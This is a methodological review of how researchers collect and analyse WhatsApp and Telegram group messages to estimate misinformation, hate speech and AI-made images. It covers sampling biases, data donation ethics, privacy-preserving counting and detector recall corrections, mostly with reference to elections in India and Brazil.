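Search terms largely determine which political groups a researcher finds. For *A First Look at COVID-19 Messages on WhatsApp in Pakistan* (2020), researchers searched for "WhatsApp" together with the names and slogans of political parties. They found 282 groups and dropped 55 that were for buying and selling or had no real conversation. A party that recruits by personal invitation would hardly appear in such a search, however active its groups were.

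Setting a minimum group size keeps researchers out of intimate groups and saves space on their phones. It also leaves out the small groups in which people know one another and may have more trust in what they read.

Length of stay matters because, in these studies, an account received only messages posted after it joined, so a team that joins after a rumour starts will miss its beginning. The Brazilian team with 81 groups stayed for 28 days. *Characterizing Attention Cascades in WhatsApp Groups* (2019) covers 120 groups followed for more than a year, and the team could not add more because its phones ran out of memory. *A Sticker is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024) draws on a larger collection of more than six million messages from 1,063 groups over four months of Brazil's 2022 election campaign. Micallef and colleagues found that their phones did not download pictures and videos automatically,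 even with the setting switched on. A team that overlooks this will lose the files most likely to contain synthetic media.

Researchers also have to decide whether to announce themselves. A common compromise, which the Pakistani team used, is to state the research purpose in the account's profile and not post in the group, so members find out only if they open the profile.

### What the 13% estimate rests on

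In *Images and misinformation in political groups*, Garimella and Eckles (2020) tried to measure misinformation in public groups. They searched for the names of Indian parties, political leaders and religious groups, screened the resulting links by hand and joined over 5,000 political groups. They collected 1.6 million images between October 2018 and June 2019.

Three journalists labelled 2,500 of these images: 500 chosen at random and the 2,000 most shared. They could see each image in its chat and run a reverse image search before marking it as already fact-checked and false, obviously misinformation, obviously not misinformation, or in need of proper fact-checking. Because this sample overrepresents popular images, Garimella and Eckles weighted each image by the inverse of its chance of selection. An image from the random 500 counts as roughly 3,200 images, while one from the top 2,000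 counts as roughly one.

They report that about 13% of image shares were misinformation. Their results table gives 14.3% of shares (11.1% obvious and 3.2% already fact-checked) and 11.9% of distinct images. These gaps are within sampling error. The bigger uncertainty is that 42.2% of shares were classed as unclear. If none of those were false, misinformation would make up 14.3% of shares, and if all were, it would make up 56.5%. Neither extreme is likely, but the 13% is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate, since it covers only what journalists could quickly recognise as false.

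The journalists' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.42 with the unclear category and 0.78 without it. They disagreed mostly about whether an image needed more checking, and less about whether it was false.

The sample also leans towards the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). Groups belonging to the party or to religious organisations loosely supporting it made up 24.4%, against 5% for the main opposition party, Congress. Garimella and Eckles say their prevalence figures may not hold for WhatsApp as a whole.

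Little of this misinformation required AI. About 34% of the false images were old pictures taken out of context, 30% were memes with false quotations or statistics, and 10% were edited photographs. The study is therefore a useful record of what circulated before generative AI, which researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it.

### A lower figure from party workers' groups

Chauchard and Garimella (2022), in *What Circulates on Partisan WhatsApp in India?*, found far less misinformation in groups run by local party workers. The researchers entered these closed groups with the administrators' consent. They began with randomly selected polling areas in ten districts of Uttar Pradesh and interviewed 2,937 party workers responsible for social media. They later asked 1,547 of these workers for access to their main group, and 533 groups (34%) ended up in the data.

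| | Garimella and Eckles | Chauchard and Garimella |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Over 5,000 public political groups across India | 533 closed groups in one state |
| Way in | Advertised links | Added by the administrator |
| Images labelled | 2,500 | About 40,000 |
| Labellers | Three journalists | Twelve research associates, at least two per image |
| Judged false | About 13% of shares | 2.2% of images |

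Stricter coding explains part of the gap. Chauchard and Garimella counted an image as false only if two coders marked it false. Including images that only one coder marked false raises the figure to 5.1%, still well below 13%. The coders often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa, was 0.32). Professional fact-checkers might have recognised more fakes. Timing may also matter, because Garimella and Eckles covered the run-up to the 2019 election and a period of tension with Pakistan, whereas much of the second collection probably came after the vote.

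The groups also differed. Coders classed only about 41% of the images in the party workers' groups as partisan or possibly partisan. Much of the rest was greetings, religious pictures and photographs of local events. Such images lower the percentage of false images but not the number that members receive, which matters more for estimating exposure. Dividing each study's images by its groups and its nine months gives roughly 36 images per group per month in the public groups and 79 in the party workers' groups. About five of these a month were false in the public groups, compared with fewer than two in the party workers' groups. The sixfold difference in percentages therefore shrinks to about threefold in numbers, though this calculation is rough because not every group was under observation for the full period.

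Hateful content was also much more common in images about Muslims. Coders judged 1.8% of all images hateful, but 21.5% of images about Muslims and 37.1% of images about Muslims shared in BJP groups. Muslims, and neighbours forming opinions of them, may have good reason to care more about these higher rates than about the average.

### Vaccine messages labelled by medical professionals

dos Santos, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)*, show what expert labelling adds for health content. They started with several years of messages from large Brazilian public groups, which earlier researchers had found mainly through political search terms. They selected texts containing Portuguese words for vaccination, including disguised spellings such as "v4c1n4", and removed near-duplicates. This left 80,257 messages from 932 groups.

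Four medical professionals, new to this kind of work, practised on three batches of messages while the team refined the instructions. They then labelled 950 messages chosen at random. At least three of the four judged 286 of them, or 30%, to be misinformation. Agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.62, but the experts split two against two on another 84 messages. The team counted these as not misinformation. Counting them as misinformation would raise the figure to 39%.

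The 30% includes more than false statements. The experts also labelled as misinformation a message saying that China had admitted its COVID-19 vaccines were not highly effective, which dos Santos and colleagues discuss among messages that work by insinuation, framing or selective facts. This definition is sensible for a doctor worried about vaccination rates, but it is broader than the one most fact-checkers use. The figure also can't be compared directly with the Indian ones, because it covers only texts that mention vaccination and counts near-identical messages once, however often people posted them.

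### Twenty groups in one town

A much smaller sample can reveal what a search for links would miss. The Pulitzer Center's *How Digital Witness Lab Analyzed Data From BJP WhatsApp Groups* (2024) describes how the journalist Srishti Jaswal collected messages in early 2024 from 20 groups in Mandi, a northern Indian town of about 26,000 people. Ten were openly BJP groups, five were ordinary community groups, and five were "surrogate" groups, which party workers ran or helped to run without a party label.

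The analysis covered 8,169 messages from the weeks around the inauguration of the Ram Temple in Ayodhya, which many saw as the start of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's election campaign. During the inauguration, average daily messages rose from 124 to 234 in the BJP groups and from 129 to 255 in the surrogate groups, but only from 62 to 72 in the community groups. The team identified the surrogate groups by interviewing party workers. A search for party names would probably have missed these groups, and a researcher reading their titles might have mistaken them for neighbourhood groups.

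Jaswal chose the groups because people were promoting them locally, so the sample can't be used to estimate prevalence in Mandi, let alone India. She looked for popular groups from other parties and found none. The team tried to label disinformation but stopped because it didn't have time to check enough messages. Under the team's unusual definition, a group was public if it had at least six members and a public purpose. Administrators had invited Jaswal to some of the groups, so some may have been closed by the more common test of whether a link was openly posted.

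### How Telegram differs

Telegram lets researchers download public channels and groups through an official interface, including messages posted before data collection began. In *TeraGram*, Golovin, Mohr and colleagues (2026) used it to collect 5.9 billion messages from about 712,000 channels and groups, going back to 2015. The data include view and forward counts, and often link a forwarded message to its source. A researcher can therefore start collecting data after an election and still see how many views a post received, which is impossible on WhatsApp.

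However, only about 10,000 of those 712,000 sources were groups. The rest were one-way channels, so the collection is more useful for studying what people broadcast than what they tell one another.

Golovin and colleagues found their sources by snowball sampling. They began with the 100 largest political channels, followed forwarded messages to new ones and gave priority to those that others forwarded most. *TeleScope* (2025) describes a similar search that led from 251 channels to more than 1.2 million. Snowball samples tend to stay close to the channels they start from. *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of a Middle East crisis, found that its snowball sample over-represented one political sphere. It added channels by searching with five terms for each of five perspectives, including the Israeli, Palestinian and Iranian. WhatsApp researchers could use the same number of search terms for each party,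 though this won't help with parties that don't advertise.

Telegram's message history also has gaps. *Rapid Mobilisation and Organisational Fragmentation* (2026), a study of Italian student protests, includes messages from chats that later closed. The researchers have those messages only because they collected them before losing access. The chats' administrators blamed Telegram for the closures.

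### From public groups to private ones

Samples of public groups overrepresent politics, because researchers search for it, and the few people who post most. In Garimella and Tyson's groups, 1% of users sent 37% of the messages. Members were often strangers, and every group included people from more than one country. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (2024) used donated messages instead. Regional and personal groups, such as those of family and friends, were the largest category there in India, Indonesia and Colombia, and political content also appeared in non-political groups. A public sample can show which political claims are circulating, but not how many reach a family group or what relatives say in reply.

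It is unclear whether public groups contain more misinformation than private ones. Bosch (2025), in *Researching Political Communication on WhatsApp*, argues that misinformation is more likely to spread in closed groups because they escape public scrutiny. Garimella and Eckles also suspect that open groups lack some fringe and extreme material. Yet the closed groups that Chauchard and Garimella studied contained less misinformation than the public ones. Those closed groups were for party workers, though, and may be no more like family groups than public groups are. No single correction factor can convert a public-group percentage into a private-group one.

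People may also behave differently when they know outsiders are present. Hudson and Bruckman (2004), in *Go Away*, tested this in online chatrooms. In some they announced that they were recording, sometimes offering a chance to opt in or out, and in others they entered silently. Members objected to being studied, and Hudson and Bruckman later concluded that members' expectations of privacy conflicted with how public the chatrooms were. WhatsApp users who object can remove the researcher or move the conversation elsewhere. Researchers who announce themselves therefore risk losing the groups that object most, which may be the ones with the most to hide.

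Chauchard and Garimella's data allow a partial test of whether people post more carefully when they know they are being watched. The administrators knew about the researchers, but ordinary members did not. If being watched had made people much more careful, administrators should have posted a smaller share of false images. In BJP groups, coders judged 5.1% of administrators' images false, compared with 1.8% of all images, so administrators were not hiding all their false images. They might have posted more of them if nobody had been watching, or they might have forgotten about the researchers.

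The absence of an item from a sample supports only a limited conclusion. If it appears in none of *n* randomly chosen groups, the 95% upper limit on the share of groups that contain it is about

**3 / n**

With 1,000 groups the limit is 0.3%. If there were 100,000 public political groups in the country, the item could still be in 300 of them. Even this is optimistic, because real samples are not random. The formula also doesn't cover private groups, where many of Checkpoint's unmatched images may have come from. Failing to find an AI-made recording in public groups is therefore only weak evidence that it didn't circulate.

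### Entering without every member's consent

The usual defence of silent observation is that members of a public group already share their messages with strangers. Garimella and Tyson point out that WhatsApp told users in its privacy policy that other members would see their messages and phone numbers. Asking every member for consent is also impractical, since people join and leave all the time, and requiring everyone's agreement would let one person spreading false medical advice block a study of that advice. Micallef and colleagues obtained a waiver of informed consent partly because asking would have affected their findings. An ethics committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also approved a waiver for Garimella and Eckles.

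An open link is weak evidence of what members expect. *Designing and Testing a Mobile Application for Collecting WhatsApp Chat Data* (2024) cites research showing that users do not expect or want researchers to collect messages this way, even when the chats are effectively public. The person who posted the link may not have asked the other members, and an administrator's consent does not cover them either.

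Joining a group also gives the researcher a list of members' phone numbers, and belonging to a religious or political group can itself be sensitive information. Udupa and Wasserman's introduction to *WhatsApp in the World* (2025) describes checkpoints in Cameroon's English-speaking regions where officials search travellers' phones for "incendiary" messages. A leaked membership list could put people there in danger.

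Barbosa and Milan (2019), in *Do Not Harm in Private Chat Apps*, urge researchers to avoid covert methods, be open about their work and anonymise people fully. They also argue that researchers should deal with consent at other points besides the consent form. Researchers who observe silently can meet only part of this standard, even with a statement in the account's profile.

European data protection law does not settle the argument. Chauchard and Garimella rely on Article 6 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which allows some processing in the public interest without consent. A data compliance officer at Leiden University reviewed their project. Data about political opinions and religious beliefs also fall under the stricter Article 9, which permits research without explicit consent only under further conditions.

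Joining silently is easiest to justify in a group of several hundred people that a political party uses to broadcast to voters, provided the researchers publish only totals and delete the phone numbers. It is much harder to justify in a support group of 40 patients whose link has ended up on a listing site. Both groups are technically public, so researchers should consider a group's purpose and the likely harm to its members before joining, and leave if they find they have misjudged either.

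## Collecting messages from private groups by data donation

In data donation, members of private groups agree to give researchers messages from their own phones, usually after software has removed names and phone numbers. Donations include groups that a stranger couldn't join or find by searching for invite links, such as a family's WhatsApp group. Because each donation is tied to a person, analysts can also count how many messages reached each donor. But many people refuse, and those who agree are also sharing what everyone else in the group wrote.

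### From a QR code to a stored message

Garimella and Chauchard built WhatsApp Explorer, the tool used for the main Indian collections. It uses the "linked device" function that lets people read WhatsApp on a computer. Linking requires a second screen, which many people in India and Brazil lack, so a field worker visits with a tablet. The developers also found that meeting in person built trust.

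The field worker explains the study to a potential donor and hands over a flyer with a hotline number. *Protocol / Data Donation Program*, the project's plan for its ethics committee, requires donors to sign a consent form and confirm that they understand the flyer and know they can leave at any time. Donors receive phone credit worth 250 rupees in India or 25 reais in Brazil. If someone refuses, the field worker writes down the reason.

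The donor then scans a QR code with their own phone, and the tablet lists their groups. According to *WhatsApp Explorer*, the software preselects every group with more than four members and at least 15 messages in the past two weeks, and locks the rest. The size limit is meant to exclude groups made up of a nuclear family. Donors can deselect any group, and can share the previous two months of messages, the next two months, or both. Field workers may glimpse group names but never see messages, which go straight to the researchers' server.

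Google's Data Loss Prevention software replaces names, phone numbers and email addresses with codes, and the researchers later delete the key that could reverse them. The server computes a hash of each picture and video before other software blurs faces and car number plates, so that researchers can still match copies. Files that appear in at least five donated groups, about 1% of the content, can stay unblurred if they contain nothing personal. Before any analysis, team members check the material for identifying details that the software missed.

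The server has to keep the original images until all the donations are in, because nobody can know before then which ones appear in five groups. The protocol prohibits ever storing content that still identifies people, but it also describes keeping original images until collection ends.

These safeguards make some AI-made content harder to study. Blurring destroys the facial detail needed to recognise a face swap, except in widely shared files. The protocol also rules out storing audio messages, which would exclude every cloned voice note. However, an earlier version of *WhatsApp Explorer* lists audio among the files the tool downloads every night. It is therefore worth checking whether a donated collection contains any audio before drawing conclusions from a lack of cloned voices.

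### Who donates and what they leave out

In August 2023, the developers tried random sampling in one district of Uttar Pradesh. They planned to approach 800 people but stopped after six days because the share who donated never passed 15%. More than half of those they approached had no smartphone, had no mobile data at the time, or used WhatsApp too little to qualify, so the rate among people who could have donated was at least twice the overall rate. In Brazil, the developers only asked people whether they would donate. In one northern state, 35% of eligible people said yes, though fewer would probably have donated.

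The developers then switched to quota sampling, asking 35 recruiters to each find about ten donors near their own homes, with a set mix of demographic characteristics. This produced 379 donors and 1,094 groups at a fraction of the cost. But nobody recorded how many people the recruiters approached, so the refusal rate is unknown. Even a sample that matches the census on age and caste can contain too many people who trust the recruiter or worry little about privacy.

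Refusals can leave researchers very uncertain about how many people received AI-made material. Suppose 30% of eligible people donate, and 20% of those donors have received an AI-made video. The true share among all eligible people could be anywhere from 6%, if no refusers received one, to 76%, if all of them did. Researchers can narrow this range by asking refusers two or three questions about their groups and comparing the answers with donors'. They can also randomly vary the payment offered for donating. If the larger payment brings in donors whose groups contain noticeably different material, the people who still refuse probably differ from donors too.

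Donors can also withhold groups. In the Indian pilot, the average donor belonged to 14.6 groups with more than two members, was allowed to share 2.9 of them under the tool's rules, and shared 2.5. In Brazil, the average donor belonged to 21.2 such groups, was allowed to share 4.4, and shared 3.4. Donors withheld 13% of eligible groups in India and 23% in Brazil, but the rules excluded about four fifths of all their groups. The rules also exclude one-to-one chats, including any with AI agents. The average donor had 140 such chats in India and 171 in Brazil.

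*WhatsApp Explorer* finds little evidence that the donated groups were a biased selection, but it compares how many groups donors shared, not which ones. Someone with ten dull groups and one full of abuse may withhold only the abusive one. If 2% of messages in donated groups are false, and 10% are false in the 13% of groups that donors withheld, the true share across all groups is about 3%, assuming the groups are equally active. Researchers could compare donated and withheld groups using the survey after the donation, in which field workers ask about up to five groups, including withheld ones.

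People may also post differently once they have agreed to share future messages. The two months before the visit provide a baseline because the donor did not yet know about the study. The other members, who usually still don't know, provide a comparison. If a donor's political forwards fall from ten a week to six while other members' rise from ten to twelve, the best estimate is that the visit reduced the donor's forwards by six a week, not four. This check misses any messages the donor deleted before scanning the code.

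### The Uttar Pradesh collection

The largest test of the method took place in Uttar Pradesh around the 2024 general election. Liu and colleagues and Nemani and Garimella (2026), in *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, give different accounts of the data:

| | Liu and colleagues | Nemani and Garimella |
|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2023 to June 2024 | April to September 2024 |
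| Places | 100 villages | 100 urban, semi-urban and rural locations |
| Donors | 3,500 | 3,127 |
| Groups | 5,953 | 4,818 |
| Messages | 5,158,879 | Over 5.5 million |
| "Forwarded many times" | 74,037 | 55,936 |

The periods overlap by three months, so some donors may appear in both datasets, and adding the totals together could count them twice.

Liu and colleagues describe choosing ten districts at random, then ten villages at random in each. In every village, the survey team recruited donors non-randomly until it had filled census-based quotas for age, caste and religion. There was no quota for gender. Nemani and Garimella say instead that the locations were selected to approximate the state's mix of ages, religions and castes.

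Only about 10% of the groups in Nemani and Garimella's data were explicitly political. The others included groups for work, family, religion, news and village councils.

Recruiting donors by balanced quotas does not produce a balanced set of messages, because people with more groups contribute more messages. In the earlier Indian pilot, upper-caste donors had many more large, active groups than lower-caste donors, and Hindu donors had more than Muslim donors. An analyst who wants to describe what a typical person receives should therefore give equal weight to each donor rather than to each message.

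The analysis also needs weights to correct for the oversampling of viral messages. Nemani and Garimella kept every message labelled "forwarded many times" (viral messages) and a 5% random sample of the rest. Viral messages make up a fifth of the resulting 273,913, compared with about 1% of the full collection. An unweighted percentage from this set would therefore give viral messages about twenty times the weight they have in the full collection.

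### What the viral messages contained

Smaller studies have looked more closely at viral messages. In *Deciphering Viral Trends in WhatsApp*, Garimella, Nayak and colleagues began with a village of about 9,000 people in the Indian state of Jharkhand. One of the researchers, who comes from the village, recruited 31 men whom he or others on the team could approach there. Most were Hindus in their twenties. The men donated 53,389 messages from 164 groups, sent in the summer of 2023, and 604 of them were labelled "forwarded many times".

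The researchers classified 26% of the viral messages as misinformation and about 20% as hate speech. Of the misinformation, 44% was anti-Muslim. About 30% of the villagers are Muslim, but none of them took part, so the study covers much of what Hindu men received about their Muslim neighbours but not what those neighbours received. The 26% applies only to viral messages. The 158 false items made up 0.3% of all the messages, and nobody checked the non-viral messages, about 99% of the total, for misinformation.

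The same paper compares these results with donations from university students in Indonesia and from users in Colombia. Misinformation made up 30.5% of viral content in Indonesia and 10.5% in Colombia. False messages in India were mostly about politics and religion, while those in Indonesia were mostly about health and religion. In Colombia, 45% were political. The samples differ too much to rank the countries, and the Indonesian percentage is based on 53 false items.

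Across the three countries, the researchers found 275 false items, which other group members almost never corrected. In the Indian data, they could see only the ten messages before and after each item, so they might have missed a reply that came the next day or in a private chat. Fact-checkers had already debunked 97 of the 275 items (about 35%), so matching viral messages against existing fact-checks would have missed most of the misinformation. Using AI models instead of human coders would not easily find the rest, since Nemani and Garimella found models much less reliable at labelling misinformation than at recognising political content.

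### Reconstructing a cascade when most groups are missing

Donations also contain clues about how a message travels between groups. Liu and colleagues used their Uttar Pradesh donations, collected with WhatsApp Explorer, to reconstruct cascades, the trees of groups through which copies of a message spread.

They began by matching copies, which gave them the time at which each message first appeared in each donated group. They dropped messages that appeared in only one group. The data do not include the source of each copy, so they inferred it from timing. If group *u* had the message a time Δ before group *v*, their model makes the chance that *u* passed it to *v* proportional to

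**e^(−Δ/α)**

where α controls how quickly the chance falls as the delay grows. Software then searches for the set of links that best explains all the observed times.

This produces only fragments of a cascade. To estimate the rest, Liu and colleagues assumed that each group passes the message to *b* others, that this continues for *h* steps, and that every group has the same probability *p* of being in the sample. They set *p* at 2% and chose the *b* and *h* that would best reproduce the fragments. A complete tree of this kind contains

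**1 + b + b² + … + b^h = (b^(h+1) − 1) / (b − 1)**

groups. The last column below applies this formula to their average estimates.

| Type of message | Breadth *b* | Depth *h* | Groups reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 3.82 | 4.92 | About 990 |
| Hate speech | 3.78 | 4.89 | About 910 |
| Misinformation | 3.68 | 4.86 | About 770 |
| Other viral messages | 3.47 | 4.77 | About 530 |
| Unlabelled messages | 2.85 | 4.50 | About 170 |

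Small differences in breadth and depth compound into large differences in reach. Liu and colleagues estimate that harmful messages reach about five times as many people as normal ones, and nearly twice as many as normal messages that also went viral. The second comparison is fairer because a fact-checker looked for harmful content only among messages labelled "forwarded many times", so every harmful message in the study was already viral, while most normal ones were not.

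Missing groups can distort the shape of a cascade in either direction. If a message passes through five groups in a row and researchers see only the first, third and fifth, four steps look like two. If one group passes a message to two others and researchers see only those two, the one that received it first may look like the source for the other, so that two separate branches look like a single chain.

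Liu and colleagues tested their method on simulated cascades. With 2% of groups visible, the errors for long cascades were below 4%. For short cascades, the method overestimated depth by 23% and underestimated breadth by about 10%. Under the formula above, these larger errors make the estimated number of groups about a third too high. The depths estimated from the real data are closer to those of the short cascades.

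The assumed 2% sampling rate has a much larger effect on absolute reach. With Liu and colleagues' estimates for a sampling rate of 1%, the formula gives about 1,570 groups for misinformation, compared with about 310 at 5%. In both cases, misinformation reaches four to five times as many groups as unlabelled messages, so the relative finding is much more dependable than any estimate of the number of groups.

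Even the relative finding assumes that every group is equally likely to be in the sample, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. A group enters the data if at least one of its members donates it. If each member has an independent chance *s* of doing so, the probability for a group of *n* people is

**p = 1 − (1 − s)^n**

The median group in this collection has 104 members. If all of them live in a sampled village where 1% of residents donate, the chance that the collection includes the group is 65%. If they are scattered across the state, which has 3,500 donors among more than 220 million people, the chance is below 0.2%. A rumour that stays in the sampled villages will therefore appear much more widespread than an equally common rumour that travels around the state.

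Dropping messages seen in only one group creates another bias. At a sampling rate of 2%, a message that reaches ten groups has a 1.6% chance of appearing in at least two of the sampled groups, while one that reaches 500 is almost certain to. Most small cascades disappear from the data, so the ordinary messages that remain are unusually widespread. The estimates would therefore understate the gap between harmful and ordinary messages.

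### Group members who never agreed

One person's consent can expose hundreds of others. The average donated group in the Indian pilot had 195 members. If Nemani and Garimella's 4,818 groups had the same average size, their 3,127 donors gave access to groups with about 940,000 memberships, or about 300 per donor. This counts a person once for each group they belong to. WhatsApp Explorer also collects an anonymised version of the donor's address book, which may include people who are in none of the groups.

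The developers do not ask these people for consent. They try to protect them through anonymisation, which they accept will never be perfect, and rely partly on the public interest in the research to justify this. CORDIS's *Polarizing Chats?*, a project report from the European Commission's research information service, adds that many large groups in India and Brazil are semi-public in practice because organisers add people without properly asking them. This suggests that the groups are not intimate, but it is a poor reason to skip consent, since someone whom a political party added without asking has not agreed to join the group or to take part in the research.

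Removing names and numbers also leaves other clues to a person's identity. A message about "the pharmacist's daughter who left her husband last month" would identify her to anyone from the village. A human reviewer might catch this, but would have to read the message to do so.

*Creating Group Rules with AI* (2026) asked group administrators about letting Meta's chatbot read their groups' messages to draft rules. Many felt they had no right to decide alone, and several wanted members to give explicit consent that they could later withdraw. Almost all strongly opposed sharing sensitive messages, such as those about political views or health. Administrators might be more willing to donate messages to a university study that anonymises the data, but researchers studying persuasion most need political and health messages.

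Letting donors withhold groups does not solve the problem, because another member can donate the same group. Researchers could also collect only past messages, have the donor post a notice, and then delete the messages of anyone who objects. The notice could not change what people had already written. But it would reveal to the whole group who had shared their conversation, and some donors would reasonably refuse to post it.

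### Counting messages without reading them

Another approach keeps researchers from seeing the messages at all. *Synopsis* (Xiao, Gorelick and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets journalists count donated messages about a topic without opening any of them.

The donor's software turns each message into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and shortens it. Because a message can often be reconstructed from its embedding, the software then makes two versions, one accurate and one with random noise added, and splits both into secret shares for several servers. To store the number 7, one server might hold 52 and another −45. Neither share reveals the 7, but the servers can follow a protocol to calculate with it. The messages stay secret as long as at least one server is honest.

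A journalist enters a sentence, a date and a limit on how different a matching message can be. The servers compare the sentence with every embedding from that day, still working on shares, and add up the matches. Before releasing a count from the accurate copy, they add random noise to it. The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single message can affect the answer. If *X* and *Y* are two databases that differ by one message, then for any possible answer

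**Pr(answer from X) ≤ e^ε × Pr(answer from Y)**

A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. With ε = 1, adding or removing one message can make an answer at most 2.7 times as likely.

Repeated questions would gradually reveal more about the messages, so each day's messages have a limited privacy budget. Asking for an accurate count always uses some of it. A journalist can instead ask whether the count exceeds a threshold, which uses the budget only if the answer is yes. When the budget runs out, the servers delete the accurate copy of that day's messages but keep the noisy copy, which journalists can query as often as they like.

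Xiao and colleagues tested the system on Hindi messages from 12 public groups, using discussion of the Ram Temple as the topic. For 3,442 messages sent over 26 days, the average errors in the daily counts, weighted towards busy days, were:

| ε | Accurate copy | Noisy copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.4 messages | 65 messages |
| 1 | 0.6 messages | 39 messages |
| 4 | 0.1 messages | 2.2 messages |

The noisy copy tends to overcount messages, because the random changes can push more unrelated messages into the matching range than relevant ones out of it. It still showed roughly when interest peaked. Queries to the accurate copy then identified 22 January 2024, the day of the temple's inauguration. The researchers already knew that date, so this tested whether the system could recover a known event.

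Rare items are much harder to count because the noise added to an accurate count is the same size whether there are two matches or two thousand. At ε = 0.2, the noise averages about five messages in either direction, which would hide a cloned recording that appeared twice that day but hardly affect the count for a major news story. Combining many days helps because the errors partly cancel out.

Journalists using Synopsis also have to know in advance what to search for. They can't open a matching message to see whether it repeats or debunks a rumour, or to judge whether AI wrote it. Synopsis is therefore better suited to tracking a claim a tipline has already identified than to discovering new AI-made content. The published test covered only text.

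Searching all 5.5 million Uttar Pradesh messages should be fast enough, since a query takes about a millisecond per message, or roughly an hour and a half in total on similar hardware. Planted donations are a bigger worry. WhatsApp's encryption does not let a recipient prove that a message is genuine, so a campaign able to imitate the donation software could submit invented messages. A researcher might notice odd messages in an ordinary donated archive, but nobody would be able to read the messages donated through Synopsis.

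## Counting AI-made and harmful messages

After collecting messages, researchers must work out which ones AI made and which ones could do harm. Software can sort millions of pictures, but it misses many good fakes and flags some real photographs. People judge meaning better, but they are slow and often disagree. The most thorough count so far combines software with human judgment and covers groups in Uttar Pradesh during India's 2024 general election.

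### From two million images to a percentage

In *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections*, Chauchard and Garimella (2026) used messages that 3,547 people in nine districts donated from their phones from March to July 2024. The donations contained about 5.5 million messages, including 2.1 million images, from roughly 6,500 groups.

The researchers drew a random 10% of the images, or about 210,000. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that anyone can download, screened them and flagged those that might be AI-made. OpenAI's GPT-4o then checked the flagged images, and human experts reviewed the 3,158 that remained. This order reduces the number of images that need the more expensive checks. The first pass should flag too many images rather than too few, because later stages can remove false alarms but can't recover images that the first pass rejected.

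To find out how much Gemma had thrown out, the researchers ran it on a benchmark of images of known origin. They also audited some of the images it had discarded from the WhatsApp sample.

The procedure directly detected AI in 0.7% of images, or about 1,470, so the experts seem to have rejected roughly half of the images the two models flagged. After correcting for AI images that Gemma missed, Chauchard and Garimella estimate the share at about 1.1%, with a 95% interval of 0.9% to 1.8%.

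### Correcting for what the detector missed

The correction depends on detector recall, the share of truly AI-made items that a procedure finds. If the reviewers have removed all the false alarms, then

**true prevalence = detected prevalence / recall**

Gemma's recall on the benchmark ranged from 0.98 for images made with Stable Diffusion XL, an older generator, to 0.49 for images from the more photorealistic FLUX.1. The published correction from 0.7% to 1.1% implies a recall of about 0.64.

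| Recall | Corrected prevalence | AI images in the sample of 210,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 (Stable Diffusion XL) | 0.71% | About 1,500 |
| 0.64 (implied by the correction) | 1.09% | About 2,300 |
| 0.49 (FLUX.1) | 1.43% | About 3,000 |

The right row depends on which generators people in Uttar Pradesh were using, and nobody knows that. If each of the two named generators made half the AI images, recall would be 0.735 and the corrected figure would be 0.95%.

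Almost all the uncertainty comes from recall. With 210,000 images, the random sampling error in the 0.7% is only about 0.04 percentage points either way. But the upper limit of 1.8% corresponds to a recall of about 0.39, which is lower than Gemma's recall on any generator in the benchmark.

An audit of discarded images is imprecise because it finds so few AI images. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 discards and find four AI-made images. The 95% interval for the true rate among discards then runs from about 0.16% to 1.0%. Adding the 0.7% already detected gives a total between roughly 0.9% and 1.7%, a range nearly as wide as the published interval. Checking 10,000 discards would make the range much narrower but would take ten times the labour.

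The 1.1% is better read as a lower bound, because the correction covers only the first pass. GPT-4o and the experts must also have rejected some AI images. If each of these two stages accepted 90% of the AI images it received, overall recall would be 0.64 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.52, and prevalence would be about 1.35%. Conversely, if a tenth of the images that the experts accepted were really ordinary photographs or heavily edited posters, the corrected figure would fall to about 1.0%. None of these adjustments brings the figure close to 10%, so the finding that AI images were rare is fairly safe, although the exact percentage is uncertain.

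### Why the best fakes are undercounted

A general-purpose vision model recognises AI images largely by visible flaws such as waxy skin, garbled lettering or a hand with six fingers. These clues disappear as generators improve. Human reviewers can't catch the images the model misses, because they see only those it has flagged and rely on many of the same clues.

The audit has the same weakness. A reviewer who sees a flawless synthetic photograph among the discards will probably mark it as real, which makes the audit overstate recall. A benchmark avoids the problem because its makers know where each picture came from, but its mix of generators and subjects won't match what people send on WhatsApp.

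Falling recall can also hide a trend. If true prevalence doubled from 1.1% to 2.2% while recall halved from 0.64 to 0.32, the measured rate would be 0.7% both times.

Ready-made chatbots can't reliably identify AI-made messages. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute. Between February and August 2026, its researchers got AI tools to produce fake election material, including a memo on government letterhead and a picture of someone stuffing a stack of ballots into a drop box. They then asked chatbots whether the material was authentic. Most answered incorrectly, even when they had generated the image.

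The chatbots again failed to spot AI-generated images after California's AI Transparency Act took effect. The law requires companies to attach origin information to the images they generate, but *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots don't check for it. The fake images showed realistic scenes of events that never happened, so they resemble harmful election content more closely than most of the AI images in the Uttar Pradesh groups do. Chatbots also have trouble with real photographs. In a Columbia University test, seven chatbots tried to verify ten photojournalists' pictures, and none correctly identified where the pictures came from (RNZ, 2025).

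Specialised detectors often label real images as AI-generated. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) audited five of them for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. Together, the tools mislabelled authentic images 13.33% of the time, and one did so 40% of the time.

A false positive rate of 13.33% greatly inflates a count of something rare. Suppose 110 of 10,000 images are AI-made. A detector with that rate will wrongly flag about 1,320 of the 9,890 real images. Even if it also catches all 110 AI images, more than nine in ten of its flags will be wrong, and counting flags would give a prevalence of 14% instead of 1.1%. This is why the slow human stage is worth the time it takes.

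### What forwarding removes

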